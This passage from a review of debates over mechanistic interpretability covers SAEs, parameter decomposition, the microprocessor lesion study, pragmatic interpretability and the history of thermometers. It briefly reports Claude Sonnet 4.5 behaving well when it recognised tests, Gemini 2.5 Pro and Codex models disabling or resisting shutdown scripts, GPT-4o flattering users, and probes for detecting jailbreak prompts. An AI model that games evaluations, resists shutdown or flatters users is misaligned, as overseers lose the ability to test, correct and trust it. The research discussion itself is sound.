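| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answers on those concepts. "Attention" here means explaining a model by which words it attends to. No family of methods in the table meets all three standards. The grades are judgements, and other researchers might grade the methods differently. Some evidence supports the "no" for SAEs. For example, researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to hold up on ordinary web text. The table is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability as a whole,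 because it leaves out activation patching, a causal method, and Lee and colleagues say that causal methods more often make claims that a test could refute.

### Continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues think researchers already do a lot of useful checking, but in places where few people will find it. For instance, someone re-examined the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task with a different test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result is in a comment under a blog post, along with doubts about how to interpret it.

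The proposed platform would let researchers post such results at any time, together with failed and unfinished experiments, and attach them to a particular claim or plot. It would supplement peer review. Reviewers, who currently get little credit for checking other people's work, could build a public portfolio, as programmers do with code. The community would turn practices that prove useful into shared guidelines, and the proposal cites reporting standards in biology as a precedent.

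An invented audit shows how a guideline might help. A hospital uses a model to flag possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients, and researchers claim to have found the components that do the reasoning. The auditors rerun the experiments with new seeds and equivalent prompts and get similar figures, but notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several components that looked important have a negligible or negative effect, so they reject the central claim even though the result was repeatable.

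The platform would also record which claims depend on which. If a study failed an audit like this one, software would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Researchers who disagreed about what a claim depends on could keep separate versions of the map. But someone would have to enter the links and keep them up to date. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform has no users yet.

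### Standards that come too soon

Critics fear that early standards would lock in the wrong concepts. Early electricians who mistook repulsion for a mechanical rebound might well have left it out of any test of electrical theories. More recently, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. If the field had adopted reconstruction as its standard, it would have been improving a score that is a poor measure of whether SAEs find the right features.

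As safeguards, Lan and colleagues propose that guidelines cover only minimal requirements, stay open to revision, and be tested in practice before anyone relies on them. They add that passing them should never count as proof. They answer the objection that it is too early for guidelines by arguing that first drafts would bring disagreements into the open, while waiting could leave the field too large and varied to organise. Specific techniques change quickly, but Lan and colleagues expect general approaches such as patching and steering to last.

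These replies are most convincing for rules about procedure. Researchers can compare a method with a simple baseline, try it on a random network and report the cases where it fails without agreeing on what a feature is. Other rules, such as the requirement that every component of a circuit be necessary, depend on a theory. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that networks can contain backup pathways, which take over when another pathway stops working. In such a network, removing a component the network normally uses might change nothing, and an auditor who followed the rule would wrongly leave it out of the circuit. Researchers would have to decide what they mean by a circuit before they could write a better rule.

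## The view that the field's basic concepts must change first

A third group of researchers thinks the trouble over what counts as a circuit is part of a more general problem. If researchers divide a network into the wrong parts, they can describe each part carefully, get the same description in every lab and score it on a shared test, and still have little to build on once somebody finds better parts. This group therefore thinks the field needs the right units of explanation before its results can add up. The best illustration is an experiment on a machine that engineers already understood completely.

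### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502 computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections between 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. That team had also built a simulation that gave the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

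Engineers describe this chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of small stores called registers, often using an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this description the standard methods of neuroscience would recover.

For the lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all the games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped exactly one. No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some of the 186 were. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as addition, that one game may need during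 start-up and another may not.

The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | What it seemed to show | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | Physically, there is only one type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct connection with brightness |
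| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | A map of influences between regions | Some of the influences are real, some are false and some are missing |
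| Summarising all activity with six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both exist, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the failure. Starting a game involves many operations, so a lesion does not isolate any one of them. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. The methods also did not look for parts nested within larger parts. A better theory would have helped too, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

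Interpretability researchers use very similar methods. Removing a component is a lesion, and collecting the images that excite a neuron is much like measuring its tuning. An SAE does much the same job as the six-signal summary. So, as with the Donkey Kong transistors, a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specialised for it.

In other ways, interpretability researchers are better off. Jonas and Kording used only whole games because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one computation at a time. A researcher who patches activations can use two prompts that differ only in who gives something, which cancels out much of the model's other computation. Researchers can also check a description by building the part it describes, as Olah's team did with the curve detectors. But people designed the chip in neat modules, and training may not produce anything so tidy. The experiment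 is therefore good evidence that complete data and standard methods are not enough, but weaker evidence that new concepts are the only remedy, since Jonas and Kording also listed cleaner experiments.

### Two waves and two crises

Lee Sharkey, first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, blames some of the field's difficulties on concepts it took from neuroscience. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that the field has had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks. This contradicts the common description of interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet reached what Kuhn called normal science.

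The idea that networks represent things, and spread these representations over many neurons, came from those fields, as did many of the methods. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel were looking for the stimuli that most excite a nerve cell, and neuroscientists have long burned or cooled parts of the brain to see what stops working. Even the standards for a good result are similar. Finding a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a human brain counted as a contribution in 2005, as did finding a "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network in 2021. Sharkey admits that this is a subjective way to see the field, and that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

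Within the inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers set out to show that networks contain meaningful structure at all, and they mostly looked for it in single neurons. Polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. Neuroscientists had been reporting such neurons, under the name of mixed selectivity, since perhaps 1998, so Sharkey thinks the crisis came from importing only part of what neuroscience knew. The second wave began around 2022, when researchers turned from neurons to directions and then to SAEs. By 2025 Sharkey saw a second crisis, and he thinks the final trigger was Google DeepMind's report that SAEs did worse than simple probes.

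He lists the anomalies that the second wave has not resolved:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey suspects that many of the other problems follow from this one.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions instead of a single direction, and researchers have no general way to find them or to tell where one stops.
- Features lie in particular geometric arrangements relative to one another, and the theory doesn't explain why.
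- Small SAE dictionaries miss features, while larger ones split a broad feature into several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting. Feature absorption is a related problem.
- A representation may extend over several layers or attention heads. The proposed fixes either contradict one another or leave the other anomalies alone.
- SAEs have had mixed results on practical tasks.

Feature splitting is the strongest argument for new concepts. A catalogue of features can't accumulate if a larger dictionary replaces the old entries instead of adding to them, and the entries may also change when researchers retrain the same SAE. Still, some findings have held up when researchers changed their units of analysis, as the single-neuron map of curve detectors did when they turned to SAEs.

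### Breaking up the weights

Sharkey's tentative remedy is parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights rather than its activations. It assumes that a network doesn't use every part of its weights on every input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part shouldn't change the output on a text unrelated to the sky. Sharkey calls such parts mechanisms, and he redefines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

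*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an early version, which looked for the set of components that gives the shortest description of what the network does on each input. It was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper version and tried it on somewhat larger models, though still small ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a third version to a whole language model. It works as follows:

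1. Write each matrix of weights W as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder: W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ. Each piece c detects one pattern v_c in the incoming activations and adds one pattern u_c to the output. Training keeps the remainder Δ small.
2. Train a helper network to give each piece a score g_c at every word of the input, from 0 if the model can do without the piece there to 1 if it can't.
3. Multiply each piece by some number between g_c and 1, and require the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece that scores 1 stays as it is, while a piece that scores 0 can be removed, weakened or kept. The method picks some of the multipliers at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
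4. Penalise high scores, so that each input needs only a few pieces. Add a further penalty for pieces that many inputs need, which discourages one piece from doing several unrelated jobs.

Training adjusts the pieces and the scores together. The third step is strict because it covers every combination of removals. Suppose one piece raises a word's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a looser test would count both as dispensable. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so the strict test counts both as important.

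Made-up components would also pass the looser test. Someone could invent one component for each training text, chosen to give the right output on that text, and add a final component to make the sum come out right. The result would be a giant lookup table that could be made without looking inside the network. It fails the strict test, which requires the output to stay right even when components invented for other texts are switched on.

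The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces. Training used about 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 mattered at any one word.

Two of the results are relevant to Sharkey's anomalies. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. In transcoders, the relatives of SAEs that Anthropic adopted, the number of items in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The team also found a pair of pieces that made the model attend to recent words across several attention heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, so the method seems able to handle a computation spread across several heads.

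Other results are less encouraging. When the team kept only the pieces that mattered for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. They note that an SAE in just one layer of GPT-4 had reached 10% on the same measure, though comparisons between such different models are rough. By searching, the team could also find combinations of supposedly dispensable pieces whose removal wrecked the output. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this a good decomposition should withstand. They suspect that a perfect score is the wrong goal, because with enough searching one can exploit faint noise in parts of the network that are hardly in use.

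They also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning still did better than the hand edit on the surrounding text, but worse on other text. The team chose this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

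All of this comes from the method's developers. They have fairly good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in this model, but much weaker evidence that the pieces are the network's actual mechanisms.

### A poor paradigm or none

Some readers of Sharkey's post doubted that parameter decomposition would change the basic concepts much. One rewrote part of his argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and thought the argument worked about as well. Sharkey replied that he had never called the method a new paradigm, and that it was bound to resemble the second wave because he had designed it to fix the second wave's anomalies.

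Another reader wanted to reserve the word "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with no remotely satisfactory framework for the questions that matter. This view has some merit. The closest thing the field has to a shared theory is the hypothesis that features are directions. If researchers look for the direction of some concept and fail, they can't easily tell whether their data were poor, the model lacks the concept, or the model represents it in some other way. The hypothesis therefore mostly explains successes after the fact, whereas researchers should also be able to use a paradigm to predict results.

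A reader asked Sharkey what researchers should do differently if he was right. Sharkey wasn't sure the question had much practical importance, and said that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. The label probably matters little, since both sides think the present concepts are inadequate. Their more useful disagreement is about how far to look for better ones. The reader who rewrote the argument suspected that the whole framework was wrong, because years of easy experiments on language models had taught researchers so little. Sharkey guessed that the right ideas were closer to the current ones. Someone who agreed with him could reasonably work on parameter decomposition, while someone who agreed with the reader might look outside the field.

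### Features and explanations in philosophy

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" to mean either part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. For example, researchers can ask whether a language model represents facts about its user, which is a question about content, and whether one neuron or a pattern across many carries those facts, which is a question about vehicles.

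The distinction matters for whether findings can add up, because a finding about one may still be right when a claim about the other is wrong. Two teams could disagree about which direction stands for French and still agree that the model distinguishes French from other languages.

Williams and colleagues also ask what an explanation should do. Philosophers of science describe a mechanistic explanation as an account of how the activities of organised parts produce a phenomenon. Such an account requires evidence about behaviour as well as about the parts. For instance, one can understand a transistor's role only after learning what the circuit around it does. Behavioural tests can also help researchers choose between candidate algorithms, because different algorithms tend to fail in different unusual cases.

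Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best division may depend on the researcher's goal. This view is hard to reconcile with the search for the mechanisms a network itself uses. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that this search requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

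The microprocessor example suggests that both sides could be partly right. Gates, adders and registers are all correct ways to divide up the chip, and each is useful for different questions. "Donkey Kong transistors" are a mistake at every level. If networks are similar, findings can add up before researchers agree on a single correct unit. But researchers need to know how findings at different levels relate, and they need ways to reject units that don't correspond to anything in the network.

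### Theories of how training produces structure

Jonas and Kording could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. A theory of training might give interpretability researchers similar hints about what to look for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory, which it calls learning mechanics, is emerging. Learning mechanics would relate to interpretability as physics does to biology. It would start from the equations of training and predict broad quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

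Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, to the behaviour of infinitely wide networks, and to simple laws for how performance improves with scale. One of their best examples is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now tune a small network, which takes less compute, and reuse the result on a large one.

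Later work can build on a result like this, although the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic widths. But the result concerns how to train a network, and interpretability researchers need to know what the trained network will contain. The most relevant evidence that Simon and colleagues cite is that different networks often learn similar representations, perhaps because the data have a structure that any good network must capture. A theory of that structure might predict which features to expect. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't yet know how widely the similarity holds, and how much of it they find depends on how they measure it.

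## The view that usefulness should be the judge

Better concepts will help only if large networks have explanations that people can grasp, and if researchers can tell when they have found one. Sceptics think a complete mechanistic account of a large network may be unattainable, or too complicated to use. Pragmatists leave that question open, but worry that researchers may not be able to tell when they have found such an explanation, so they want researchers to judge their work by whether it solves real problems.

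### Whether a large network can be explained

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, draw on the study of complex systems. Meteorologists do not forecast weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Large AI models also have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that such models reason in steps a person could follow.

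They also argue that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for someone to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Researchers can summarise the main patterns, but a lot of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

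This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. It is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, because understanding how a model picks "Mary" over "John" would not make the rest of the model unnecessary. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because someone who wanted to be sure that a model never deceives its users would have to rule out exceptions anywhere in the network.

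Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports them. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, uses for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and want it to get fewer resources. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to steer models. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, and their examples leave out successes such as the handmade curve detectors.

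### Linear probes and harmful prompts

The most recent disappointment on their list is a comparison that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. The team wanted a task it could describe without mentioning interpretability, so it chose to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to trick a model into complying.

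A detector might learn to recognise particular jailbreaks instead of harmful intent, so the team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

All the detectors read activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A linear probe used a weighted sum of all the activations, while an SAE probe used only a few items from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. If the items stood for concepts like danger or violence, a probe using only a few of them should have been less likely to pick up accidental cues.

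The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE item could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 items could, and it did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

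The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost some information that mattered for the task.

SAEs were useful in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An item for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because only the harmless data contained questions. The team removed this cue and others like it before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs.

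The team could not tell why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. The SAE may also represent accidental cues just as well as real ones. The team called the result disheartening but said it was not enough on its own to make them change direction. They moved away from SAE research because other groups had also reported poor results in probing, steering, and making models forget dangerous knowledge.

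### Choosing work by its results

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, drew a more general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. During 2024 the team had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely its SAEs reconstructed activations. It now thinks this slowed its work, because nobody knew how much a somewhat lower error mattered.

The team's main aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to go well. It wants researchers to choose an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task that shows whether they are getting closer to it. It also wants them to try the simplest methods first, including just reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether the work looks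 promising.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness, and subtracting it raised the rate to roughly 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort that had gone into them.

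This is a strong case for simple methods but a weaker one for choosing the task first. Google DeepMind itself says the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful while he is still looking for one. DeepMind thinks his team can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

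DeepMind wants ambitious reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among several" and admits that important discoveries may come disproportionately from undirected work. But it argues that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many researchers, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good by being pragmatic. The team also continued its work on SAEs, and DeepMind announced a second version of Gemma Scope later that month.

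### Whether people use explanations

If usefulness is the standard, it matters whether anyone outside the field uses its explanations. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely influence real work. They used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 25.

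About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. More than half claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, meaning consistent with what the model being explained does. The language model recorded what the papers claimed and did not assess the quality of the tests.

The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Eight had not tested faithfulness, or had assumed it. But 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, which counts against the claim that explanations rarely matter. However, people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite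 earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

The survey has limited bearing on mechanistic interpretability because most respondents had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Moshkovitz and colleagues also say their criticism is not mainly about research that examines a model's internals for the sake of scientific understanding. They want the field to set clearer goals before it develops more methods. They consider the objection that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. Their reply is that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving, while explanation research has no such clear sign of progress.

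### The case for curiosity

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the pragmatic turn with a story about Venetian glass. David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, writes that the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles by 1600, which let people with poor eyesight keep working. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass for a telescope and showed Venice's senators ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical value to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

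Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. It gives people a second example of thinking, one they can take apart. They can now investigate questions about belief and meaning scientifically, whether or not the answers are useful. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story also partly supports the pragmatists, because Galileo's lenses came out of a practical trade.

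A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the related argument that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. If they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years, the reader said, they might have worked on something else. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since a field can depend on rare discoveries and still make most of its progress in small steps.

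### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal that DeepMind gave up. Gao compares studying a model from outside to finding a bug by printing messages as a program runs. Each message reveals a little, and together they may mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

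In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook likewise argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that studying its parts separately will not show this.

Gao thinks ambitious researchers can measure their progress too. They can replace a feature's activations with the ones its explanation predicts, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use easier ones and gradually make them harder.

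The circuit that researchers found in 2022 for the Mary-and-John task included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and still left out a large part of the network. By 2025 Gao's group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trained new models with very few connections to do this, so the comparison does not show that anyone could explain an ordinary model this simply. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

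One reader doubted that Gao's goal made sense, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader asked why Gao wouldn't call the work pragmatic if a more reliable answer would be enough. Another reader replied that the two approaches still differ in how much they can help safety work. If developers train a model against a simple warning signal, the model may learn to hide the signal, whereas a deeper explanation might let them correct the cause.

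### Whether engineers need theories

Christopher Potts, who defends benchmarks, answers several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Some sceptics think networks are too complex to explain. Potts replies, much as Olah did, that networks should be easier to study than living things, and adds that biologists are not discouraged. The microprocessor experiment is a reason to be cautious about this argument too.

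Other sceptics regard AI as engineering and think trial and error works well enough. Potts compares them to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear, or epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. He believes that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually, and notes that number theory seemed useless until modern encryption. His examples don't include fields that never became useful, so they show that a theory can become useful after a long time, but not how often this happens.

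Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved AI. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image networks to find a better network. The later discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better versions of a rival type of language model. Potts disagrees with those who think interpretability is just analysis, and says the best techniques also help people improve models directly.

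Another objection comes from Rich Sutton's Bitter Lesson, the claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Potts answers with the example of how language models keep track of word order. Researchers studied the limits of an early scheme and designed new ones that helped make very long inputs possible. More computing power alone would not have fixed the early scheme, and the new ones did not build in knowledge about language.

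He counts these studies as interpretability even when researchers relied on intuition and informal experiments. With such a broad definition, we would expect interpretability to have helped. The examples therefore support the value of analysis in general more strongly than the value of circuits or SAEs.

Potts finds the objection about safety hardest to answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they didn't use circuit analysis. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite. The Sonnet 4.5 audit soon provided a candidate, although Google DeepMind describes the audit's main result as an application of work on model internals rather than a gain in understanding.

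### Knowledge or technique

DeepMind thinks interpretability has contributed to safety mostly through methods, because facts about today's models may not be useful for later ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes pragmatic research will add up to a science. For example, researchers DeepMind supervised found SAE features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. DeepMind values this finding more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it revealed about why models make things up.

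Techniques can accumulate. A steering method that worked on one model is worth trying on the next, and a team that knows which simple methods to compare against is less likely to fool itself. One reader defended DeepMind's approach by quoting Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms win by solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. Franklin's success with the Leyden jar fits that description, but he was trying to explain the jar, not make it store more charge.

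A task produces knowledge when success on it would be unlikely if the researchers' explanation were wrong. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 met this standard only partly. It gave good evidence that the original score of 0% was misleading. But Lindsey's team also found directions that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the audit did not establish exactly what the successful direction represented. Google DeepMind thinks it possible but unlikely that this direction contained something related to misalignment and caused the bad behaviour itself.

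Another project shows how a task can test an explanation. The researchers compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could do this too if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to do it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would be surprising if the guess were badly wrong. Later researchers could build on that result even if they had no use for the hybrid.

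*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that such projects may lose out because interpretability methods take extra work and then have to compete with methods that never look inside the model. The essay argues that the research that survives will be whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it explains anything. DeepMind's rules offer some protection against this. They require new techniques to be compared with simpler methods, but for an explanation, a prediction that comes true can be enough.

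Even a good explanation may apply to only one model. DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told it that shutdown did, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the same clarification. DeepMind could only speculate about the reason because it had no access to those models' internals.

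## How other sciences came to share instruments, materials and tests

Lack of access is one obstacle to building on other people's work. Researchers in other sciences have struggled to do so because their instruments gave different readings, they studied different materials, or they had no common measure of success. The histories of thermometry, virus genetics and protein structure prediction show how scientists dealt with these problems and how much they had to agree on beforehand.

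### Thermometers with nothing to check them against

The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote *Inventing Temperature* (2004) after noticing a circular problem in testing thermometers. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing this means comparing the mercury's volume with the real temperature, which requires a thermometer that is already trusted. A theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but testing the theory also requires a thermometer. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being completely stuck at this point.

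NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book of the same name, describes the problem in general terms. Someone wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only a quantity Y, such as the height of a liquid. They need a law X = f(Y), but they can't find f by experiment unless they already know X. Readings can differ greatly depending on the liquid. If thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water are each marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26.

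Even the 0 and 100 marks on a thermometer were hard to fix. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, when the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings for boiling water. Jean-André De Luc, a leading authority from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air was interfering. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, but the purified water reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively, which made it a worse standard than ordinary water. Scientists got a more reliable standard by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water and controlling the pressure. Later work showed that dust and other impurities help ordinary water to boil regularly.

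De Luc also tried to find out which liquid was best. He mixed hot and cold water in various proportions and compared each thermometer's reading with the temperature he had calculated for the mixture. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for example, should settle halfway between the two temperatures. Where the calculation gave 40 on his scale of 80 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his test depended on the assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which his critics did not share. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

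### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he changed something that should not matter, such as the kind of glass or the density of the air inside. If they disagreed, that type could not be measuring temperature accurately, whatever temperature was. He also compared air with another gas. The largest disagreements in the readings that NYU reproduces are:

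| What differed | One reading (°C) | The other (°C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in two kinds of glass | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |
| Air at two densities | 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |
| Air and another gas | 320.68 | 317.73 | 2.95 |

Mercury thermometers failed the test and air thermometers passed. The test needed almost no theory beyond the principle that an object has one temperature at a time. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to correct for a little air in some thin tubes. Chang defends this because the correction was small and mercury was reliable enough at those temperatures. The test depended on whether the final readings agreed.

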